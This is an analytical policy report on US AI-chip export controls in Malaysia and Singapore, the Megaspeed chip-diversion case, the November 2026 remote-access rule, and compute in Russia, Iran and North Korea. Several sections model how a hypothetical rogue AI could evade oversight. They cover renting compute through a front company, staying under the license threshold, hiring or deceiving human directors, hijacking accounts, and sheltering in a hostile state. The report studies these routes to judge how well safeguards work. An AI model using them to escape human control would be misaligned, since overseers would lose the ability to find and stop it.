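When the US announced that advanced chips for Malaysia would need licenses, Johari told data center operators to comply. He said the new rules would give investors "clear direction" and that the government would inform all 117 approved projects once it had the details, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

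Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysian officials were asking the US embassy and trade representatives how the licensing would work and what the rule meant for data centers that serve third parties. The second question matters a great deal in Johor, where many companies run chips for others. Johari expected that US authorities could require more extensive customer checks on deals involving non-US customers.

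He was less accommodating about past shipments. He said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had illegally re-exported chips, and that anyone making that claim should produce the shipping manifests. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. The government would presumably also want evidence before acting on a report of a rogue AI, which is harder to document than smuggling.

Malaysia acted faster when the US named specific companies. On November 24, after BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, MITI said that the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) would advise every data center operator not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. MITI also said, citing MIDA's records, that one of the companies listed under Malaysia was neither an operator nor a tenant there. So officials evidently have some information about tenants, even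 though the law doesn't require operators to disclose the end users behind them.

When Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim seemed to take a harder line in parliament on December 1, he was mostly discussing chips made in Malaysia, which has a large semiconductor industry. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he was prepared to accept a US condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He would not accept similar limits on companies from China or anywhere else, which he said must remain free to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets.

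Anwar also said Malaysia had concerns about the new American restrictions on chips for overseas data centers. He did not say that operators could ignore them or that Chinese companies had a right to rent Nvidia chips in Johor. His remarks are evidence that Malaysia wants to keep Chinese investment, but they don't show that it would refuse an American request to shut down a particular customer.

Malaysia would have a lot to lose by refusing. The United States was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion, compared with around RM38 billion each from China and Singapore. Google has a $15 billion project there. Johor's data centers also need a steady supply of American chips, and 62 of the approved projects had yet to open.

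Data center companies might act against a rogue AI before the government did. Banking executives told Teoh in November that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stalled, and they expected delays of up to six months while lenders waited for clarity from Washington. One investment banker warned that "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you". If US officials told a company in Johor that one of its accounts belonged to a rogue AI, the company would therefore have a strong reason to close it that day, even if Malaysian law didn't require it, though identifying the account would be difficult.

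## The Megaspeed case: how well hosts and suppliers know who uses the chips

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and put most of its operations in Malaysia. US officials suspect it diverted some of the chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. The officials began investigating in 2024 and blacklisted the company in November 2026, but by early December nobody had publicly accounted for all the chips or named everyone who had used them. The case is the best available test of how long a user can stay unidentified in a compute hub.

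### A new company with billions to spend

Megaspeed is a "neocloud", a company that buys AI chips and rents out access to them. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, founded it in its present form in 2023. It was formerly 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story. Speedmatrix, the company that reportedly ran chips for Alibaba in Johor, is Megaspeed's wholly owned Malaysian subsidiary.

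Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. Thairath Online, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, puts the number at about 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells. At the end of 2023, Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash, or about $1 for every $800 worth of chips it went on to buy. Lenders or customers can legally finance such purchases, but the gap gave suppliers a good reason to ask who was paying.

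The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian unit bought nearly $2 billion worth of chips, mostly from an intermediary, the American branch of a Chinese company under US sanctions. The newspaper's reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office on a weekday and found two employees.

Megaspeed's ownership is unclear. Cheong and Lim (2025), in *The Megaspeed Mystery*, tried to find the Singaporean businessman behind it and could not. They went to the address of his investment company and found a co-working space, where a receptionist had no record of the company. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Nvidia said that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that its owners and operations were entirely outside China.

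This disagreement matters because of the US rule on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese, its unlicensed imports could have been illegal under that rule, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

### Where the chips were

At least three companies rented space to Megaspeed or Speedmatrix: YTL, which owns the Johor site; Bridge Data Centres, which belongs to the American investment firm Bain Capital; and the Singaporean company DayOne. DayOne leased Speedmatrix 18 megawatts, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

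Those 18 megawatts could have powered only a small share of the chips Megaspeed bought. If half of its 136,000 chips were Blackwells, at 350 per megawatt, and the rest were H100s, at about 700 per megawatt, running them all would take about 290 megawatts. That is 16 times the DayOne lease and about a fifth of Malaysia's data center capacity, although some of the chips went to Indonesia. The sizes of the other leases aren't public, so the gap doesn't show that chips were missing.

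Inspections left the same doubt. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that US officials who visited a Malaysian site in late 2024 found servers still in their crates. Megaspeed had imported more than 68,000 Blackwells, but Nvidia's own visits found only a few thousand in data centers and others in warehouses, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, which also relays Bloomberg. A company might store chips in a warehouse while it waits for a building or a grid connection, or while it prepares to ship them elsewhere, and a single visit can't show which.

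Megaspeed is alleged to have sent chips to China. Renting them to a Chinese company that used them remotely was a separate matter and generally legal at the time. *MegaSpeed*, a short entry by Nanos, Nishball and Patel in a guide to cloud providers, names Alibaba as the primary customer. A large remote customer could explain why Megaspeed bought so many chips, even if none reached China.

In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwells in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. The link makes the allegation more plausible but does not by itself show that those chips came from Megaspeed.

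### What the governments did, and when

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) describes the later steps. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement jointly inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

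Singapore's police confirmed in October 2025 that they were also investigating Megaspeed for suspected breaches of domestic law, according to a CNBC story reposted by Newsio. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong later said that Singapore had brought Huang in but released her because it had no basis for prosecution. He said the investigation of the company and discussions with US authorities were continuing, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

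Malaysia hosted most of Megaspeed's operations but took the least action. On November 10, 2026, its trade minister said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later, his ministry said it had never cleared either company. According to Teoh, the ministry said officials had visited Speedmatrix's sites only as part of regular monitoring of the industry.

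Public pressure partly explains the timing. In early November, reports of an affair between Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led him to resign, though Nvidia reinstated him on November 23. The same day, BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed (Revell 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*), Speedmatrix and five other companies to the Entity List. One of the five is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

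BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. It did not say that any diversion had happened, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. The companies now need a license for anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will refuse applications by default. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. It also said it was investigating its own export practices, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026).

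### How the knowledge was divided

Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through distributors, server makers and cloud companies. Tom's Hardware argues that this makes export rules hard to enforce, because the rules depend on where a chip ends up and who uses it, and Nvidia may not know either. The other parties each had different information.

| Party | What it could know | What it could have checked |
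|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | What it sold, and what its staff saw on visits | Whether the chips on site matched the chips sold |
| Megaspeed and Speedmatrix | Their customers and the location of every chip | Who was behind each customer |
| Landlords | The tenant's name, leased space and power use | Who used the servers, if the lease required disclosure |
| Malaysia | Customs records and approved data centers | Whether chip imports matched installed capacity |
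| Singapore | Company records and the executives themselves | Who owned and financed the company |
| Washington | Nvidia's sales records from May 2025, and its own inspections | Whether those records matched Malaysian customs data |

The most useful comparison was between chips imported and power installed, and Malaysia could have made it by checking its customs records against the landlords' leases. Journalists made a similar comparison from outside, using customs data and Megaspeed's declared data center capacity. Malaysia had reason to look because it had reportedly been tracking Nvidia chips since March 2025 under pressure from Washington (Lim, 2025, *Malaysia is reportedly tracking the flow of Nvidia chips*).

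But even a perfect count would have shown only where the chips were. An investigator needed Megaspeed's customer records to learn who was using them, and Malaysian law did not require the company or its landlords to disclose end users.

Those who had information about Megaspeed also did not readily share it. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed by June 2025, but that October it described the company as "a small commercial cloud" after visiting its sites, according to CryptoRank's *Nvidia Megaspeed investigated in Singapore*. It also said it had found no evidence of diversion. The US government disclosed the "no sell" listing 17 months after Nvidia made it. A landlord that had known about the listing might have questioned Megaspeed more closely.

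Customs data reportedly show that a batch of chips still reached Megaspeed in November 2025, five months after the listing. A server maker or distributor may already have had those chips when Nvidia acted.

### Where cooperation failed

On November 12, 2026, Singapore's authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in a 2025 investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed. Four days later, the US government described an inspection it had carried out jointly with Singapore in June 2025. Both accounts can be true, since the two sides could have visited an office together without sharing their evidence.

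The two countries were also enforcing different laws. Singapore isn't obliged to enforce another country's export controls, but lying there about where goods are going can be a crime, as Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* explains. To prove such a lie, prosecutors need to know where the chips went, and that information may be in American or Malaysian files.

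Most of the chips were in Malaysia. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on November 13 that the country had received no formal request for help from Singapore or the United States, which were both investigating, but that it would cooperate. This was nearly two years after the reported US inspection in Malaysia. American officials may have dealt with Malaysian officials informally, or kept the matter to themselves to protect a criminal case.

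Responses came much faster once BIS published names. Malaysia warned data center operators the next day, according to *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026). That same day, DayOne, which hopes to sell shares in the United States, began telling its lenders that it was ending its contract with Speedmatrix. Bridge Data Centres also had financial reasons to remove Megaspeed, because it was trying to raise billions of dollars for expansion.

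So the failure was mostly in sharing information, not in refusing to act. None of the three governments openly protected Megaspeed. But until the listing, Malaysia and the landlords had no official finding to act on, and the American investigators who suspected the company had no power to close its accounts in Johor.

### Nvidia's conditions on its partners

There seems to be no public account of how Nvidia checks the customer information it requires from its cloud partners, or whether they keep to its 49% cap on Chinese business.

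Checking the cap would be difficult. Nvidia would have to decide whether 49% refers to revenue, chips or hours of use, and then compare a partner's figures with the partner's invoices or usage logs. An invoice might name only a reseller. The staff who visited Megaspeed's sites could count the servers, but they could not determine customers' nationalities by inspecting them.

The Megaspeed case raises doubts about the cap. If Alibaba was Megaspeed's primary customer, Chinese business may well have exceeded 49%, though a primary customer can account for less than half of a company's sales. It is unclear whether the cap applied to Megaspeed at the time. Nvidia said the company's services were permitted, but that is a weaker assurance than a published audit.

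Nvidia does have a powerful sanction, because it can stop shipments to whole countries without knowing who the individual customers are. According to *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI server shipments to Malaysia* (Liew, 2026), the company reportedly told its manufacturers in late November to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after Washington tightened its rules.

### What prosecutors and trade records have found

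In Singapore's largest known case of this kind, prosecutors allege fraud involving servers worth more than $390 million that may have contained Nvidia chips. In March 2025 the law minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the servers had gone to Malaysia but that he did not know whether they had stayed there. Singapore had asked Malaysia and the United States where they had ended up, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). In July 2026 prosecutors added fraud and money laundering charges against four people and charged four companies (Hsiao, *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case*, 2026).

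The US Justice Department shut down a network in late 2025 that had allegedly used false documents and labels to send tens of millions of dollars' worth of H100s and H200s to China. By November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. A Chinese national was also charged that month over 917 allegedly smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held the usual eight chips, there were about 7,300 chips in total.

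C4ADS looked for diversion in trade data instead. It counted 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong or mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in about six months. At that price, roughly $30,000 per chip, the 50 shipments would have contained about 440 chips.

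C4ADS says these figures almost certainly understate the true volume. It counted only chips that the records named explicitly, so it would have missed any that smugglers had mislabeled. The Singapore case alone involves about 29 times the value of all 50 shipments, though prosecutors have not shown that those servers reached China. The count is good evidence that the routes exist, but it doesn't reliably measure how many chips have used them.

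### Would a rogue AI stay hidden as long?

The case gives some support to the fear that a rogue AI population could hide behind a real company. If two governments and Nvidia could not publicly account for 136,000 chips, they could easily miss the 96 H100s that might keep one large model running, which is about 0.07% of Megaspeed's purchases.

Megaspeed also attracted attention in ways that a small renter would not. Its chips crossed borders and appeared in customs records, and its spending was far out of proportion to its size. A rogue AI that rented computing time would import nothing, so investigators would have to notice something else, such as a strange payment or a cyberattack that they could trace to a particular server.

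But Megaspeed had things that a rogue AI might lack, including human staff to sign leases and meet inspectors, and access to billions of dollars. It may also have had a major Chinese company as its main customer and, if the accusations about Huang's ties to Beijing are true, a state with an interest in its success. A rogue AI would have to hire people or deceive them, and each could become suspicious or talk to the police. Human staff can also be a weakness because the authorities can bring them in for questioning, as Singapore did with Megaspeed's chief executive.

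Megaspeed's cloud was also hard for strangers to use. Nanos and colleagues tried to test it and could not get access to any of its services. A company that rents most of its chips to one large customer may be opaque to regulators and still be useless to an unknown newcomer. A provider with thousands of small customers and weak checks would be more useful to a rogue AI, but the Megaspeed case is little evidence of how long such a provider would take to notice one.

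The two-year delay also may not predict how quickly governments would act against a rogue AI. Chip smuggling is a trade offense, and prosecutors often work quietly for years to build a case. They would probably move faster against an AI that was attacking computer systems. But governments would still have to convince each other, and the police complaint from Singapore suggests that even friendly governments may share too little evidence to do that quickly.

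The response to the blacklisting shows that, after they agreed on a name, cutting off a tenant could start quickly but take longer to finish. Malaysia and DayOne took about a day to start cutting Speedmatrix off, but DayOne was still "moving to terminate" the contract on December 3, ten days after the announcement. Ending a lease is slower than suspending an account, and it does not delete anything stored on the tenant's servers.

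## The November 2026 rule on remote access and on five more countries

Until November 2026, renting Megaspeed's chips to a Chinese company over a network was generally legal. BIS issued a rule to close that route on November 16, a week before it blacklisted Megaspeed, and the rule took effect on November 19. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. They also need a license to send these chips to most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are.

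### Why renting a chip was not an export

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing. BIS concluded that export rules did not cover selling computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

This fitted BIS's understanding of an export. A company exports something if it ships hardware abroad, sends software code abroad or lets people abroad download it. A remote customer sends in data and gets back results, while the chip stays where it is. BIS treated software on American servers in much the same way. Foreigners could use it without an export taking place if they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

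The opinion became much more important after October 2022, when BIS began restricting AI chip exports to China. A company in Shanghai needed a license to buy an H100 but could rent the same chip in Johor without one.

Under the new rule, whether a chip needs a license depends on what the data center receiving it will do. BIS left in place the opinion that renting out a chip is not an export. Wiley concludes that the rule substantially narrows the old position without entirely overturning it. A data center can still provide a little computing power to Chinese customers without a license.

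### How section 744.24 works

The new control, section 744.24 of the export rules, covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It is in Part 744, with the other restrictions on end uses and end users.

A supplier needs a license if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the chips are for a data center that will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. As elsewhere in the export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this is the case.

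The control covers both direct and indirect access. This is important in Johor, where the builder, the tenant and the user are often three different companies. If a Singaporean cloud company rents chips in Malaysia and resells the computing power to a Chinese firm, the control still applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects exporters and data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

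Export rules often exempt a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. Section 744.24 has no such exemption, according to Morrison Foerster, so the control still applies to a covered American chip after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.

The control can also apply long after a chip arrives. Suppose an operator imports chips for an Australian customer, the customer leaves, and a Chinese company takes over the capacity. US export rules treat a change in an item's use or user within one foreign country as a "transfer", even if nobody moves the item. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the data center's owner or operator, would then need a license, even if they took no part in the original sale.

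Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This is milder than an order to stop, but it is a serious threat to a business that has to keep buying new chips.

BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, which online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS does not think these pose the same threat. A provider that relies on the exemption has to know both who its customer is and what the customer is running, because the same chips could train a language model.

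### How many chips the threshold allows

BIS defines a significant amount of computing power as more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the combined TPP of the chips. At about 15,800 TPP for an H100 and 60,000 for a GB300, the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GB300s

The 760 H100s would need about 1 megawatt. The 200 GB300s would need about 0.6 megawatts and fit into three racks of 72.

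Using several buildings doesn't necessarily keep an operator under the threshold, because BIS adds together "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator provided a Chinese company with 120 GB300s in Johor and another 120 in Singapore, each site would supply 7.2 million TPP. If the sites were linked, the total of 14.4 million would exceed the threshold.

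Several small customers might also count together toward the threshold. BIS introduced the control as covering computing power for "an entity", but Morrison Foerster describes it as covering power for "companies". On the second reading, ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each at a single site would together exceed the threshold.

The threshold is low compared with what leading AI companies use. At their full theoretical speed for 16-bit operations, 760 H100s would take a little over four years to perform 10^26 operations, or about ten and a half years at a more realistic 40% of that speed. The diffusion rule would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

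BIS said it wanted to cover computing power that could train or run advanced models. The threshold makes more sense for running them. The forum estimates that running a large model takes 64 to 96 H100s, so 760 could run 7 to 11 copies.

| Amount of computing power | TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| One large model on 96 H100s | 1.5 million | 0.13 |
| Section 744.24 threshold | 12 million | 1 |
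| Small buyer's yearly allowance under the diffusion rule | 26.9 million | 2.2 |
| Speedmatrix's 18-megawatt lease from DayOne, if full of GB300s | 378 million | 32 |
| The 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 or Humain | 2.1 billion | 175 |

Almost any Chinese company renting AI chips on a large scale in Johor would therefore exceed the limit, though a startup using a few dozen chips probably would not, unless BIS counted it together with others.

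### Licenses for five more countries

The rule formally removed the worldwide license requirement that BIS had stopped enforcing in May 2025. BIS replaced it with the older requirement for countries in groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 and D:5, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil by name. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

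For a locally owned company in Malaysia, the new license requirement is a bigger change than the remote-access control. The company could previously make legitimate purchases of any size without a license. Now its suppliers need one even if it serves only Malaysian hospitals.

The five-country requirement exempts American companies and foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is American. Google can therefore keep bringing chips into Malaysia without a license, while YTL and DayOne can't. In return for the exemption, suppliers must file reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

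BIS described this exemption only for the five-country requirement. An American cloud company that rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers in Johor would apparently still need a license under section 744.24.

The exemption makes commercial sense for Washington because it favors American cloud companies over their Asian competitors. It also has a security rationale, since US authorities can demand records from a company's US headquarters. But American ownership doesn't guarantee careful checks on tenants. Bain Capital owns Bridge Data Centres, which was one of Megaspeed's landlords.

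The rule also makes it harder for companies in countries where AI chips require a license to avoid American licensing by designing their own AI chips and having a foreign factory make them. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise, and BIS has reduced the number of ways they can do so when the designer is in one of these countries.

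### The reasons and the objections

BIS said the rule would bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. If a Chinese military contractor can train the same model on rented chips as on imported ones, a control on imports alone achieves little. BIS listed the dangers as better weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, cyberespionage and cyberattacks, theft of algorithms, and disinformation.

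The rule uses the term "super intelligence" only because a presidential order told agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". The dangers BIS lists come from foreign states and companies using AI, and they don't include loss of human control over AI.

BIS cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" for the five countries. The evidence for this is stronger for some of them than for others. Megaspeed is Singaporean, had most of its operations in Malaysia and sent some of its chips to Indonesia. Brazil has no obvious part in the Megaspeed case, and none of the 50 shipments to China that C4ADS traced went through it. Some went through India, which BIS left off the list.

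Singapore may not think it deserves to be listed as a diversion risk, and it has some grounds. It is trying to investigate diversion, and its authorities had complained only days earlier that Washington gave them little help in investigating Megaspeed. But Megaspeed grew into Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia while based in Singapore, so BIS had reason to doubt that the country's ordinary business checks were enough.

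The way the government wrote the rule also drew criticism. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had drafted the rule and told BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written, according to Stan. BIS will still have to interpret the rule and decide on the license applications.

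The Commerce Department also put the rule into force before asking for public comment. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the department did so days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia and amid reports about Megaspeed. Lawyers had expected a rule on remote access for some time, but Morrison Foerster says that other parts of the rule were unexpected.

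Companies have until January 19, 2027 to comment. Morrison Foerster suggests they focus on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centers. An operator with several sites may find it hard to tell whether they form a "unified whole", since most cloud companies connect their data centers to some extent.

The firm also calls some of BIS's assertions "contestable", namely those about the legal status of data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access before the rule. Operators who had relied on the 2009 opinion could reasonably object if BIS now treated that business as having been illegal. Their objection would be weaker if they had ignored signs that the chips themselves were going to China.

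Nvidia has reportedly already halted AI server shipments to every one of the five countries except Brazil. If BIS takes months to process license applications, the rule could delay legitimate customers for much longer than its text suggests.

### Does it apply to the UAE's approved buyers?

The wording of the rules suggests that the new control still applies to G42 and the other buyers on the UAE's approved-entity list, even though they can import AI chips without a license.

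The list, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026), lets these buyers receive chips "license-free consistent with" section 742.6, which contains the license requirements based on a chip's destination. Section 744.24 is a separate requirement based on a chip's use.

BIS had already warned in the Federal Register in July that approval "does not overcome" Part 744. BIS calls section 744.24 an "end-use control" and applies it to data centers "wherever located". When it introduced the rule, BIS described an exemption for recommender systems but none for the UAE.

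So the remote-access control appears to apply to G42 and Core42, and equally to Amazon, Microsoft and the other American companies on the list. G42 could rent at most about 200 GB300s to Chinese companies without triggering it. That is roughly 0.3% of the 70,000 or so such chips that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could hold.

This closes much of the gap that Just Security identified in the July rule. But BIS will find it harder to enforce the limit in the UAE than in Saudi Arabia. When Humain applies for more chips, BIS can ask about its customers before deciding. G42 doesn't have to apply unless someone in the transaction knows that its Chinese business will exceed the threshold, so BIS may have to discover a violation from other evidence.

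The UAE government has its own reasons to prevent violations. It promised Washington that it would cut its AI ties with China, and BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status under US export rules. A lower status would be a particular threat to the UAE, which joined the most favored group only in July.

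### What the rule would do about a rogue AI

Because section 744.24 depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, it would not apply to a rogue AI that rented chips through an Australian company with no Chinese owner, however many chips it used.

Even operating behind a Chinese company, a small population of rogue AIs could stay below the threshold. One large model running on 96 H100s would use about an eighth of the permitted amount. The threshold would therefore limit a rogue AI's growth more than its survival, and only if the AI had a Chinese connection.

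Any wider benefit would come from the customer checks the rule encourages. To show that a customer isn't Chinese-owned, a provider has to find out who owns it, and a thorough check should lead to identifiable people or a well-documented parent company. If the ownership records lead only to a co-working space, as they did when journalists looked into Megaspeed, a careful provider would refuse the business or ask more questions, even if it didn't suspect an AI.

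The provision on later changes of use could also help, because it gives providers a reason to check again when a customer's ownership changes or a reseller brings in someone new. A single check when an account opens would miss a rogue AI that later took over a legitimate company's account. But checking the company's owners again might miss it too, because the owners could be the same people as before.

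How much these checks would help depends on how providers carry them out. A provider worried mainly about section 744.24 might look closely at customers who want hundreds of chips but accept a simple declaration from those who want a few dozen. It might also do no more than compare customers' names with government lists, which would not include an unknown AI. BIS's January rule on chip sales to China required "rigorous" customer checks, but their stated purpose was to keep out unauthorized parties, such as those already restricted under Part 744.

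A rogue AI that used a real company with a cooperative human director might pass even a good ownership check. The provider would then have to catch it from how the account was used or paid for. The exemption for recommender systems will lead some providers to examine what Chinese customers run, but they have no similar reason to examine what Australian customers run.

The five-country license requirement could be more useful, because BIS can set license conditions that do more than keep out Chinese companies. It could require a Malaysian provider to verify the person behind every account, keep usage records where customers can't alter them, and name someone who can suspend an account at any hour. Until November, BIS had no routine way to impose such terms on most Malaysian buyers. There is no sign yet that it plans to impose them now, and the conditions it set in the Gulf are secret.

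Such conditions would still not cover American cloud companies, whose suppliers only have to report. They would also come too late for most of the chips already in Malaysia, where 55 data centers were operating when the rule took effect. BIS could ask about those chips when their owners apply for more, but an owner that doesn't plan to expand has less reason to cooperate. As chips age, they may become cheaper to rent. That would help a rogue AI trying to survive, since it wouldn't need the newest hardware.

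## Iran, North Korea, Russia and China: less cooperation, and how much compute

People who imagine a government sheltering a rogue AI tend to think of Iran, North Korea or Russia. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the researcher Lennart Heim points out that US chip controls covered Russia, North Korea and other arms-embargoed countries before they reached the Gulf states in 2023. BIS refuses by default to license AI chips for these countries, so it can't use future shipments as leverage, but the policy also keeps them short of chips. China is under the same controls but has abundant computing power, and it has begun talking to the US about AI incidents.

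### Russia's chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, converts chips into H100 equivalents to compare them, and counts a GB300 as about 2.5 H100s. The 35,000 GB300s that the Commerce Department approved for each of G42 and Humain therefore equal about 88,000 H100s. Measured in TPP, they equal 133,000, because the GB300's TPP is based on its 4-bit mode.

Epoch's list of computing clusters includes two in Russia that belong to the internet company Yandex. One has 1,096 Nvidia A100s and the other 1,088. Both started running in November 2021, three months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Together they have about as much computing power as 690 H100s and need less than 2 megawatts. A single US chip approval for the Gulf covers about 127 times as much computing power.

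The two Yandex clusters are only a minimum for Russia, because Epoch's list covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity as of March 2025, and Epoch now calls the list deprecated. But even if Russia had twenty times as much computing power as those clusters, it would still have less than a sixth of what Humain alone is allowed to import.

Newer hardware does reach Russia. IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* reports that Russian use of cloud GPUs was about six times higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that companies depend on foreign hardware routed around sanctions. The surveyed companies most often used Nvidia's A4000, a modest workstation card with 16 gigabytes of memory. It would take more than 300 of them just to hold the 5-terabyte model discussed in the 2024 forum debate, though a smaller model would need far fewer.

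Russia has a growing market for rented computing power but little to offer foreign customers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that no global corporation wants to give Russian state agencies access to its data or its clients' data, and that this would rule out a large international computing deal even without Western sanctions. Its example is Nebius, a Dutch cloud company set up by Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, which has a multibillion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Nebius may also take 50 megawatts of data center capacity in Saudi Arabia. If filled with GB300s, that capacity would have more than 60 times the computing power of the two Yandex clusters.

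A rogue AI in Russia would therefore have to pass as a Russian customer or break into somebody's machines. Yandex's engineers would also be much more likely to notice it than staff at a large hub, because 96 chips would be about 9% of the smaller Yandex cluster, compared with about 0.3% of a 35,000-chip site in the Gulf.

### Iran and North Korea

Epoch's cluster data can't provide a reliable compute total for Iran or North Korea because it depends on public reporting. That reporting is uneven even for open countries, and a secret military cluster would be among the hardest to find.

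According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The other 18% covers Europe, Japan, India, the Gulf and every other country, including Iran and North Korea, so it sets only a loose upper limit on how much those two have.

Smuggling records give a better sense of what a small, poor or isolated buyer might manage. The 50 shipments to China that C4ADS traced would have contained about 440 chips. If Iran or North Korea had smuggled in that many chips, all H100s, it would have 0.5% of the compute covered by one Gulf approval. This is an illustration, not an estimate of what either country has.

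Money would be a serious obstacle to anything on the Gulf scale. At roughly $30,000 per chip, the price Chinese institutions paid, 88,000 H100s would cost about $2.6 billion, before buildings and power. The 96 chips for one large model would cost less than $3 million, which Iran or North Korea could afford. A shortage of chips therefore doesn't rule out a small population of rogue AIs in either country, but it makes it unlikely that the population could grow much.

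A rogue AI would also have difficulty getting access to the chips. North Korea has no open cloud market, and almost everyone in the country is limited to a domestic network. An AI on a North Korean server would probably be there because a state organization had installed it, or because it had broken into one of the few networks with a link abroad. Iran has private technology companies and many more internet users, but its government tightly controls foreign connections and has cut most of them during protests and wars. A rogue AI that earned money online would lose that income during each shutdown.

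### What refusal would give a rogue AI

A hostile government would help a rogue AI mainly by ignoring American requests. Washington could not subpoena a North Korean data center, pressure its lenders, or threaten to cut off chips it already refuses to sell. Even if American investigators knew which building the AI was in, they might never get its account records.

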